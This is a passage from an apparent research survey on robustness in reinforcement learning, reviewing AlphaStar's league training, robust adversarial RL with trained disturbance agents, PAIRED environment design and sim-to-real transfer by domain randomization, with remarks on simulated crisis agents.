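| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The right-hand column is an average over the course of training. Self-play's Elo was only 21 points below the mixed scheme's, but at a typical moment in training, some older version of the self-play agent could beat it more than half the time, because it had forgotten how to counter a strategy it could once handle. Practising only against past versions prevented most of this forgetting but made learning much slower. The mixed scheme avoided both problems.

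### How much of the variety came from people

Without human data, AlphaStar reached an Elo of only 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Imitation without reinforcement learning reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy reached 1,020, so trial and error by itself added little even from a good starting point.

Two further uses of human data raised the agent's rating. The first was a penalty for moving its action probabilities away from those of the imitation policy, which raised the rating to 1,400. The second was to use the recorded games as a source of plans. From each recording, Vinyals and colleagues extracted the first 20 buildings and units, along with totals for what the player had built by the end. During training, a main agent often received one of these summaries and earned extra reward for following it, which raised the rating to 1,540.

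New strategies in StarCraft are very hard to find by accident. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Ordinary reinforcement learning then discourages building aircraft before the agent has learned what they are good for. DeepMind wrote that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge.

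In these experiments, human data added almost 1,400 points and exploiters added 284. The league refined and recombined human strategies far more than it invented its own. This is a serious obstacle to building a similar league for crises, because no one has anything like the 971,000 recorded human games for events such as naval blockades.

### Tests against opponents from outside the league

To check whether the league's agents could handle unfamiliar play, Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate set of validation agents. They picked 17 interesting strategies by hand, such as early flying units or the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy's base at the start of the game. Each validation agent learned to follow one of these strategies and trained without exploiters. The main agents never trained against them. As league training went on, the main agents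 won more than half of 160 games against a growing share of the 17 validation agents.

The main agents had not faced these opponents before, but the strategies were probably less new to them. The 17 plans used the same kind of summary that guided the main agents, which received plans sampled from human games throughout training. Some of those games may well have included a cannon rush. It is also easier to beat an agent that follows a plan than a skilled human who uses the same plan and adjusts it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published recordings in which top human players easily defeated AlphaStar with cannon rushes.

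Those recordings came from a trial on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, and all three reached Grandmaster, the highest division. Because the opponents were people DeepMind did not choose, many of them very strong, these results are better evidence of skill against unfamiliar strategies than any rating within the league.

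The trial was still limited. With 30 games per race, some pairings were rare, and the Protoss agent met only four Terran opponents. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not prepare for it or share what they had learned. It also played only on maps it knew. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and Vinyals and colleagues used the four that remained from the old set rather than retrain the agents. They acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

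Earlier matches suggest why repeated play matters. In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind reported drawing agents from the league's equilibrium mixture without replacement, so neither player could study one agent over several games. This version could also see everything visible to its units at once, while humans have to move a camera around the map. MaNa later won an exhibition match against a prototype that used the camera. That prototype had trained for only seven days, so the loss is weak evidence about league training in general. But when DeepMind presented the final system in October 2019, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

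### Later leagues for StarCraft

Han and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. They trained Zerg agents on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all the agents were building the same five kinds of unit, and other units had gradually disappeared from the league. A 20-day run with an earlier network ended with much the same units.

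AlphaStar's system processed training data about 50 times as fast as Han and colleagues' system, though it also had more races and maps to learn. AlphaStar's exploiters became strong in the one or two days between resets. The same number of steps would have taken Han and colleagues more than ten days. Their exploiters trained for fewer steps and started over while the main agent kept improving. They therefore stayed too weak to challenge it, so including them was not enough to make the league diverse.

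To solve this, Han and colleagues gave the exploiters better starting policies. Some started from one of six versions of the imitation policy, each fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from earlier exploiters that still won a fair share of games. They also wrote rules by hand for a few situations, such as which building to prepare after seeing signs of an air attack. The new league used a much wider range of units, though much of the added variety came from people, as with AlphaStar. The league's main agent won nine of ten games against two master-level players.

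An agent can also learn bad habits from a varied league. For a while, the main agent built anti-air defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. Han and colleagues traced this to a strong exploiter that walled itself in and then attacked from the air. The main agent had learned a rule that was true of one opponent in the league, so an opponent who built a wall for another reason could have made it waste resources on anti-air defences.

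Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found a related problem when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league. Late in training, the exploiters stopped finding weaknesses in the main agent. Vinyals and colleagues had also seen their main exploiters become less successful, and took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that an exploiter that restarts from a policy trained by imitation may be unable to find a winning plan against a strong agent, even if one exists.

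ROA-Star gives most exploiters a specific plan from a list of 193 human strategies. Some exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and practise plans it already wins with, looking for flaws in the details of its play. Others start from an agent trained by imitation and learn plans that the main agent has trouble carrying out. These plans are likely to be missing from the league.

ROA-Star also adds opponent modelling. A separate network, trained on human games, estimates what the opponent is building out of sight. The agent uses this estimate when it decides what to do, and earns a reward when its scouting makes the estimate more accurate. Huang and colleagues compared five versions after five days of training, measuring each main agent's win rate against whichever of the other main agents was hardest for it:

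| League | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's design | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow random human plans | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploiters that follow targeted plans | 21% |
| With targeted plans and opponent modelling (ROA-Star) | 50% |

Opponent modelling helped most against an army of Stalkers, a mobile Protoss unit, where it raised the win rate from 22% to 52%. Against three other strategies, the gains were 6 to 10 percentage points. An agent that recognizes its opponent's strategy can change its own plan during the game, so it doesn't need one plan that works against every opponent.

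After ten days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar agent won an average of 70% of its games against all the agents in both leagues, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star averaged 84% and won 44% against its hardest opponent. The 1% result comes from a short run on limited hardware and does not describe DeepMind's own agent, but it shows that average and worst-case performance can differ widely even with exploiters in the league.

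Huang and colleagues then ran a kind of test that the Battle.net trial lacked, in which three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star in two sessions a week apart. The players could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could beat it continuously. But the agent had been ahead early in every series, and its win rate fell as the players learned more about it and adapted between games while its policy stayed the same. In the two drawn series, it must have lost more than half of the games after it took the lead.

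### League training outside StarCraft

More recent projects have used parts of AlphaStar's method for other tasks. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) uses prioritized fictitious self-play to train drones that catch other drones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, so that it learns to exploit mistakes.

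*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for sampling opponents when training pairs of small drones, one to chase and one to escape. The first rule used only the latest opponent, the second drew equally from all past opponents, and the third drew 70% of opponents equally and 30% by the prioritized rule (1 − x)². Each method's final policies were tested in simulation against those of the other two, and its score was its win rate in its weaker role, chasing or escaping. Averaged over three training runs, the scores were 0.27 for the latest opponent, 0.40 for equal draws and 0.59 for the mix of equal and prioritized draws.

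Oddly, the prioritized agents were worse at catching a drone that hovered. The sampler had treated hovering, circling and figure-eight flight as a single opponent with a shared win rate. Once the pursuer could catch the moving drones, that shared rate was high, and the sampler rarely chose any of the three. Giving the hovering drone its own entry solved the problem. A sampling rule can only correct weaknesses that show up in the win rates, which depend on how developers group the opponents.

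Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared training methods over 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Four drones that had learned together avoided each other almost perfectly, because each had settled into its own line around the track. When the researchers raced copies of one of these policies against each other, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Drones trained against their own past versions completed about 80% in mixed races. Drones trained in a league that also included opponents from other training methods did better still and flew faster, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 5.06.

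Variety of this kind does not always help against every opponent. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. One version of the training regularly matched the agents against fixed opponents from outside the league. These agents were the hardest to beat for all four outsiders in the tests: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But the same training made them somewhat worse against stronger and more similar opponents, and they finished 17.7th on average in a tournament among 20 trained agents.

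More varied teachers did not help either. Some of Ananda Kumar's agents began by imitating five different learning algorithms and a rule-based bot, while others imitated six versions of a single algorithm. After self-play, the agents with less varied teachers beat the others. One of the varied teachers was quite weak, which may explain part of the result. Still, the number of different policies in training is a poor measure of how useful they are.

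### New strategies and new rules

Ablations are well suited to questions about new strategies because all versions of an agent can make the same moves, so differences in how easily opponents beat them must come from training. The StarCraft experiments support the conclusion that practice against past versions reduces forgetting, and that exploiters remove weaknesses left by self-play if the exploiters are strong enough and start from varied plans. Both methods should help an agent when an opponent combines familiar moves in an unfamiliar way.

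How much league training helps depends on how hard the opponent looks for a weakness. AlphaStar did very well against players who didn't know what they were facing. ROA-Star, which had more robust training, lost its early lead against professionals who had 20 games to study it. A government in a long standoff is more like those professionals, since it can watch how the other side reacts and try something else. Researchers who train attackers against fully trained Go programs search even harder for weaknesses.

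These ablations offer almost no evidence about how agents handle new rules, because the units, the number of players and the conditions for winning were the same in training and testing. DeepMind was trying to build a strong player, so it had little reason to test such changes. When it introduced the camera, which changed what an agent could see and do, it trained new agents for it, so nobody learned how the old ones would have performed.

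Geles and colleagues did test one change of this kind, the number of players. They had trained their drones in races of four. When eight drones raced, all using the same league-trained policy, average race completion fell from about 90% to 56%. Drones trained only against their own past versions did worse, so training against varied opponents still helped somewhat. But this was an easy case, because the researchers had designed the network to accept any number of competitors, and adding drones doesn't change the rules of the race.

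AlphaStar only played games between two sides, whereas a blockade can involve a third government whose aims and moves may differ from those of the first two. Its payoffs were also simpler than those of a crisis, because a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1 regardless of how much of either army survived. No agent in the league could therefore gain by finding an outcome that both players preferred to a fight.

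## Simulator experiments with trained adversaries and randomized physics

An exploiter in AlphaStar's league plays StarCraft by the same rules as the agent it is trying to beat. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary instead pushes on a simulated robot that is trying to walk, hop or balance. The pushes stand in for errors in the simulator. Researchers can train one agent this way and another with domain randomization, using the same simulated body, and then change the physics to see which copes better.

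### Simulator errors as forces

Pinto and colleagues took an idea from control engineering, that extra forces can represent a simulator's errors. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves roughly as if something were pushing against its feet. A policy that has learned to handle well-aimed pushes may therefore also handle an unfamiliar floor. The agent and the adversary both start as untrained networks with opposite rewards. They take turns learning, each for a fixed number of rounds, until neither policy changes much.

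The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. The main setting to tune is the adversary's maximum force. Raising it shifts training toward worse outcomes, much as lowering α does in conditional value at risk. EPOpt, an earlier method that He and Xu describe, applies conditional value at risk directly by training on the worst cases in a collection of simulators. A trained adversary searches for bad cases itself, but learning becomes unstable if its pushes are too strong.

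Pinto and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks. They trained 50 policies per task with each method, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The table shows the scores of each method's best policy without disturbances.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
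| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (swim with a three-part body) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policies differed little on three of the tasks. But adversarial training had a higher average score over all 50 runs on every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved easily. Its results on Hopper also varied much less between runs, so the adversary seems to have helped mainly by preventing bad runs.

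The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling and might run out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and friction, which had stayed at their standard values throughout training. They left out Swimmer, which these changes hardly affect. When friction changed, the scores of ordinary policies dropped sharply, while policies trained with an adversary held up better. Adversary-trained policies also held up better under most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The adversary had only ever pushed the robots, so what the agents learned from it carried over to kinds of change they had not met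 in training. But the experiment compared adversarial training only with undisturbed training, so it does not show whether random variation would have worked as well.

### Why one adversary can teach a bad habit

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how this training can go wrong. A robot is learning to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary's behaviour is predictable, the robot learns to push against the wind it expects. When the wind is gone, the robot keeps pushing and may fall over.

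Making the adversary's policy random does not solve this. A random policy usually adds fresh noise at every step, so the gusts roughly cancel out, and the robot never has to prepare for a strong wind that might blow steadily from either side.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. Once the robot has learned to counter one disturbance, another adversary can gain by disturbing it in a different direction. The adversaries aren't rewarded for differing from each other, but they start from different random networks, which Vinitsky and colleagues found produced enough variety. The adversaries disturb the robot's motor commands instead of pushing on chosen points of its body, and each disturbance can be at most a quarter as strong as the robot's strongest command.

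Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents had adapted too closely to their own adversaries by swapping adversaries between training runs. Every adversary had the same powers, and the runs differed only in their random seeds. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, so their training scores alone would have made them look robust. Agents trained with three adversaries did well against adversaries from all the runs. The adversaries in groups of three might have been weaker, but the agents trained against them also did better when the physics changed.

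The tests of changed physics used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a robot with four legs. For comparison, other agents trained with domain randomization, which drew a new mass and a new overall friction for each episode. The eight held-out tests for each robot gave some parts of the simulation the highest friction in that range and others the lowest. These are the average rewards over ten training runs:

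| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training with three adversaries and training with domain randomization gave similar average scores on Hopper, but the scores on individual tests differed a lot. With three adversaries, Hopper scored between 2,080 and 2,240 on five of the tests and only about 600 on the other three, where undisturbed training scored about 560. With domain randomization, it scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. Adversarial training is meant to improve the worst case, but its worst score was far lower than domain randomization's. Its adversaries searched for the worst disturbances to the motor commands, which apparently did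 little to show which friction settings would cause trouble.

A single adversary helped even less, slightly lowering Hopper's score from 1,182 to 1,094 on the wider range of masses and frictions that Vinitsky and colleagues used to tune their methods. Pinto and colleagues had found clear benefits from one adversary on the same kind of robot. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because of where the adversary could push, since Pinto and colleagues had picked points on the legs by hand. If so, some of the robustness in the earlier experiments came from the designers' knowledge of how robots fall.

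Hopper's test score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined up to eleven, the most that fit in the computers' memory. Vinitsky and colleagues had expected something like this because they kept the total amount of practice fixed. With eleven adversaries, each takes part in only about 9% of the episodes, so the agent may spend much of its training beating weak opponents. They did not test this explanation, though Han and colleagues had a similar problem with undertrained exploiters in StarCraft. Three adversaries is not the best number for every task, since HalfCheetah did better with five than with three, and more computing power might make larger groups useful.

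### Randomization that lowered the score

The low HalfCheetah score for domain randomization is surprising because the agent did badly even on conditions it had trained on. In each episode, the simulator multiplied the torso's mass by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and all friction by a number between 0.1 and 0.9. Across that same range, the agent averaged 3,864, 32% less than the 5,659 averaged by an agent trained only on the standard values.

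The randomized agent did much better at low friction than elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that it prioritized slippery floors because training rewards average performance over the friction range, so good results in one part can make up for bad results in another. This cannot fully explain the result, because the agent trained without randomization had a higher average over the same range. A better policy therefore existed by the measure that training was supposed to maximize, but the learning process failed to find it. Vinitsky and colleagues also attribute the result partly to such learning difficulties. A way of running that suits slippery floors may be easy to learn early and hard to abandon later.

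Domain randomization became the most robust of the methods when Vinitsky and colleagues changed only its friction range, to between 0.5 and 1.5. Chen and colleagues' guarantees for randomized simulators assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance, which it did not do in these experiments. The guarantees also rely on the agent having memory. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had none, so they had to run the same way on every floor.

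A crisis simulator could have the same problem. Developers unsure how aggressive a rival will be might, to be safe, train an agent against rivals with a very wide range of aggressiveness. That agent could end up handling the most likely rivals worse than one trained against a single typical rival. The developers would notice only if they tested the agent separately on different parts of the range.

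### When adversarial training becomes unstable

Training against an adversary can take longer because the agent has to learn its task while being opposed. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, trained controllers to keep a small simulated aircraft on a set path in strong wind. Some trained with random errors in the aircraft's aerodynamics, others with an adversary that chose the errors within the same limits. After 100 rounds of training, the adversarial controllers were worse, straying 5.8 metres from the path on average compared with 4.8 for the others. After 500 rounds they were better, at 4.2 metres compared with 4.9, and their largest deviation in a flight averaged 6.5 metres compared with 8.8.

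Another trained adversary generated the errors in this test, and this probably favoured controllers that had practised against one. But that adversary had learned its tactics against a conventional controller, so it was not tailored to either group's weaknesses. The test included only four controllers of each kind, and Marquis and colleagues caution that other designs could give different results.

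More training does not always solve the problem. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that taking turns can fail even in a system simple enough to check by hand. A single number x measures how far the system has strayed from where it should be, and it grows 2.7-fold at each step if nobody intervenes. The agent and the adversary each act in proportion to x, so each policy is also a single number, K for the agent and L for the adversary. Each step then multiplies x by

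2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

If this factor is between −1 and 1, x shrinks toward zero and the system is stable. If it is above 1 or below −1, x grows without limit. The agent's penalty increases with the size of x and with the agent's own effort. The adversary scores higher when that penalty is larger, but loses points for its own effort. In equilibrium, K is about −5.50 and L is about 0.88, which makes the factor 0.36.

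Suppose the agent starts with K = −4.6. Without an adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If the adversary then trains while the agent's policy stays fixed, the adversary has no best response, because it can always do better by raising L. Once L passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and the system becomes unstable.

With a better starting point, K = −6.6, the system becomes unstable one turn later. The adversary settles at L = −2.56, and the system is still stable. The agent then trains against this fixed adversary. Because the adversary's effort grows with x and counts in the agent's favour, the agent can gain by letting x stay large. It keeps weakening its control until K reaches about −2.92, where the factor rises to 1 and the system loses stability, even though each player had improved against the other's current policy.

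Zhang and colleagues prove that a more careful procedure reaches the equilibrium. After each small change to the agent, the adversary trains until it has found its best response. The proof covers only linear systems like this one, and even there the agent must be fairly robust before adversarial training can safely improve it. Its starting policy must keep the system stable against a worst-case adversary, and Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding such a policy.

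Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, describe the same imbalance in systems that are hard to stabilize. Learning to destabilize such a system is easier than learning to keep it stable, and an adversary that gets too far ahead can leave the agent less robust than before.

A more recent method changes what the adversary is rewarded for. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) have it maximize a ratio,

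(total cost to the agent) / (total squared force of the adversary).

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator of this fraction, so it helps the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The adversary can therefore gain more from a well-timed push than from a hard one. Lee and Lee trained agents with each method 20 times, then removed the adversary and tested the agents against steady forces and changed masses.

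The new method worked well on a pendulum made of two linked poles, which is hard to keep upright. Under a steady force of 4 units, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with the new method and in 54% to 100% with the main alternatives, including domain randomization and the method of Pinto and colleagues. Under a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of episodes with the new method and in at least 87% with the others. On an ordinary pendulum, the new method had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

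Lee and Lee also trained agents with random pushes. On the double pendulum, agents trained with their adversary did better than these under every steady force. Under a force of 2, for example, their cost was 0.62, compared with 2.54 for the agents trained with random pushes. When the masses changed instead, the average costs were 0.89 and 1.28, a difference small enough to be chance. The trained adversary thus clearly helped against forces, which it had applied during training, and less clearly against other changes.

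### Adversaries that build the environment

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues let the adversary build the whole environment, so it can give the agent new mazes to solve instead of only making a task harder with disturbances. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time on a grid, and the agent must reach the goal while seeing only what is nearby.

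If the adversary's reward is simply the negative of the agent's, its best plan is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better, and the adversary has no reason to build anything else. Randomly placed obstacles, on the other hand, rarely line up into walls, so the agent gets little practice with anything like a maze.

The PAIRED method rewards the adversary for the first agent's regret, using a second agent's score to approximate the best possible score in that environment. Both agents try each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average.

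The adversary and the second agent both gain from this gap, so they work as a team. They get no reward for an impossible maze. If faster solutions score higher, they also have a reason to start with easy mazes. For example, if the first agent fails in two mazes and the second agent scores 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.5 in the harder one, the adversary gets more reward for the simpler maze. Once the first agent can solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

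The hypothetical standoff from the discussion of worst-case training shows how rewarding an adversary for regret changes what an agent practises. Holding firm scores 2 against a bluffer and −10 against an aggressor, while offering a way out scores 0 and −1. Both choices score less against the aggressor, so an adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score will always send the aggressor. The agent never meets a bluffer and learns to offer every time. An adversary rewarded for regret would then send bluffers, because always offering gives up 2 points against them and nothing against an aggressor. If the agent switched to always holding firm, its regret against an aggressor would be 9. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by holding firm with probability 2/11, or about 18%.

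Whether this is better than always offering depends on how bad a war is compared with a needless concession. In this calculation, losing 9 points by fighting is only 4.5 times as bad as losing 2 points by conceding. An agent that avoids regret can therefore accept some risk of disaster that an agent trained on the worst case would refuse.

Regret has a stronger justification in tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then minimizing the largest regret also produces a policy that does so. Scores must vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups, so that failing a solvable task always produces more regret than succeeding slowly. They also prove that the agent minimizes its largest regret if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, but training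 is not guaranteed to reach one.

In experiments, the agents faced mazes that a person had designed and that were not used in training. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run at each maze:

| Training environments | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimizes the agent's reward | 10% | 0% |
| Adversary that maximizes regret | 40% | 18% |

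All three methods transferred fairly well to simple rooms with a different number of obstacles. Training with regret did better when the agent had to follow long, indirect routes, which rarely arise by chance. Even the best agents failed most attempts at the two hardest mazes.

Dennis and colleagues also used Hopper to compare an adversary that minimized the agent's reward with one that maximized its regret. They limited both adversaries at first and let them grow stronger over 300 rounds. After that, the reward-minimizing adversary drove Hopper's score to zero for the rest of training. The regret-maximizing adversary kept the task possible without anyone tuning its strength, and the agent trained against it coped better with new masses and frictions.

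The main weakness of PAIRED is that the second agent can also fail. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. The adversary gets no reward for building it, even though the first agent could learn something important from it.

Later methods mostly try to estimate regret better or replace it. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in an environment. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing estimates often miss challenging environments, especially as environments get larger. Their new estimate identifies these better, and they also give the adversary more frequent feedback while it builds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours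 levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This resembles AlphaStar's rule for its exploiters, which favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time.

### Who decides what the adversary may do

These designs isolate the effect of how disturbances are chosen during training. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, gave every method the same robots and the same amount of practice, so differences in average scores should come mostly from whether the variation was random, chosen by one adversary or chosen by several. Adversarial training and randomization are both still in use. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing robust training methods, includes both domain randomization and the adversaries of Pinto and colleagues.

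In these experiments, designers still decide what can vary. Marquis and colleagues took the limits on aerodynamic errors from flight data. In the maze experiments, the adversary could place a start, a goal and obstacles, but it could not add a second goal or a door that needs a key. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the aim of this kind of training as an agent that copes with all possible settings of certain parameters, and people choose those parameters before training starts.

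The limits of a trained adversary can be hard to recognize. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an adversary acting through the motor commands may be unable to imitate some changes in mass and friction, however well it learns. Pinto and colleagues suggest giving adversaries "super-powers" in the simulator, such as suddenly changing the friction, but someone still has to think of and program each one.

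Methods with mathematical guarantees depend on similar choices by the designer. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that, if necessary, replaces a neural network's proposed action with the nearest one that provably keeps the system stable. The guarantee covers any disturbance within bounds the designer has set in advance, but a disturbance outside those bounds can still make the system unstable.

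In a simulated standoff, a developer might let an adversary set the rival's patience, the size of its forces and the delay before its messages arrive. The adversary could discover that the agent ends up in a war when a long delay is combined with an impatient rival, a combination the developer might never have thought to test. But if every message in the simulator eventually arrives as written, training against an adversary can't teach the agent how to handle lost or forged ones.

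## Trials of simulator-trained policies on physical machines

In the tests with Hopper, HalfCheetah and the mazes, researchers had programmed every unfamiliar condition. A real robot also has to cope with slack in its gears, delayed sensor readings, worn motors and floors that vary from one spot to the next. Trials on physical machines therefore test whether variety in a simulator prepares a policy for differences that its designers did not choose and may not have known about.

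### From random pictures to random physics

Developers apply domain randomization to hardware by training a policy in a randomized simulator and then running it on the real machine without retraining.

Tobin and colleagues first did this for vision, training their system only on simulated images and testing it on 480 webcam photographs of simple shapes on a table. Its average error in locating the shapes was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

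Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the same approach to physics. A robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random point on a table. The simulator varied 95 properties, including these:

| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the standard value |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the standard value |
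| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg) |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |

The time between actions also varied, and the simulator added noise to the sensor readings. Peng and colleagues made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the same commands moved the two quite differently. They compared four kinds of policy:

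| Policy | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two policies differ only in randomization, so the rise from 0% to 67% is the clearest measure of its effect. Memory probably accounts for much of the further rise to 89%, although there were few trials.

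Peng and colleagues then held one property constant at a time during training. The success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 29% with a constant time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. It fell less with constant puck friction or arm mass, to 48% and 64% respectively.

In a last test, the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. The packet made the puck slide more easily, and the range of friction values in the simulations may well have covered that change. But the policy also coped with something the designers had not simulated, a puck resting on a bag of loose chips.

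### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Choosing 95 ranges by hand is slow, and ranges that are too wide at the start can make a task impossible to learn. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the policy's own performance set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

1. Start from a single environment based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
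2. Pick one property at random and set it to the lower or upper limit of its range. Draw all the other properties from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many successes it achieves.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.
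5. Repeat this while the policy continues to train on the current ranges.

By the end of training, the simulated cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams and its width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. Although gravity in a laboratory doesn't change, a policy that can handle this range has to correct for many kinds of unexpected motion.

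The fairest test of the method used an easier task, in which the hand turned a plain block to up to 50 target positions in a row. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with manually set ranges and another with automatic ranges, using the same network and training time. In simulation, the policy with manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the other averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 respectively, a difference the simulated scores did not predict. Engineers had tuned the manual ranges for an earlier version of the hand and had not retuned them after the hardware changed.

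For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand had to carry it out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Every trial used the same scramble, which took 43 steps, and Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy:

| Policy | Average steps completed | Completed half the scramble | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
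| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, using cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The trials in the first three rows used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, so completing the scramble counts as a solution. Nearly all cubes need fewer turns than this one did. The 20% success rate represents two successes in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The most successful policy was also trained with much more computing power, and its network was changed several times, so wider randomization ranges explain only part of its lead.

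The results depended on a more accurate simulation as well as on randomization. Akkaya and colleagues first recorded how the real fingers moved, then added tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand to match that movement, which improved performance considerably.

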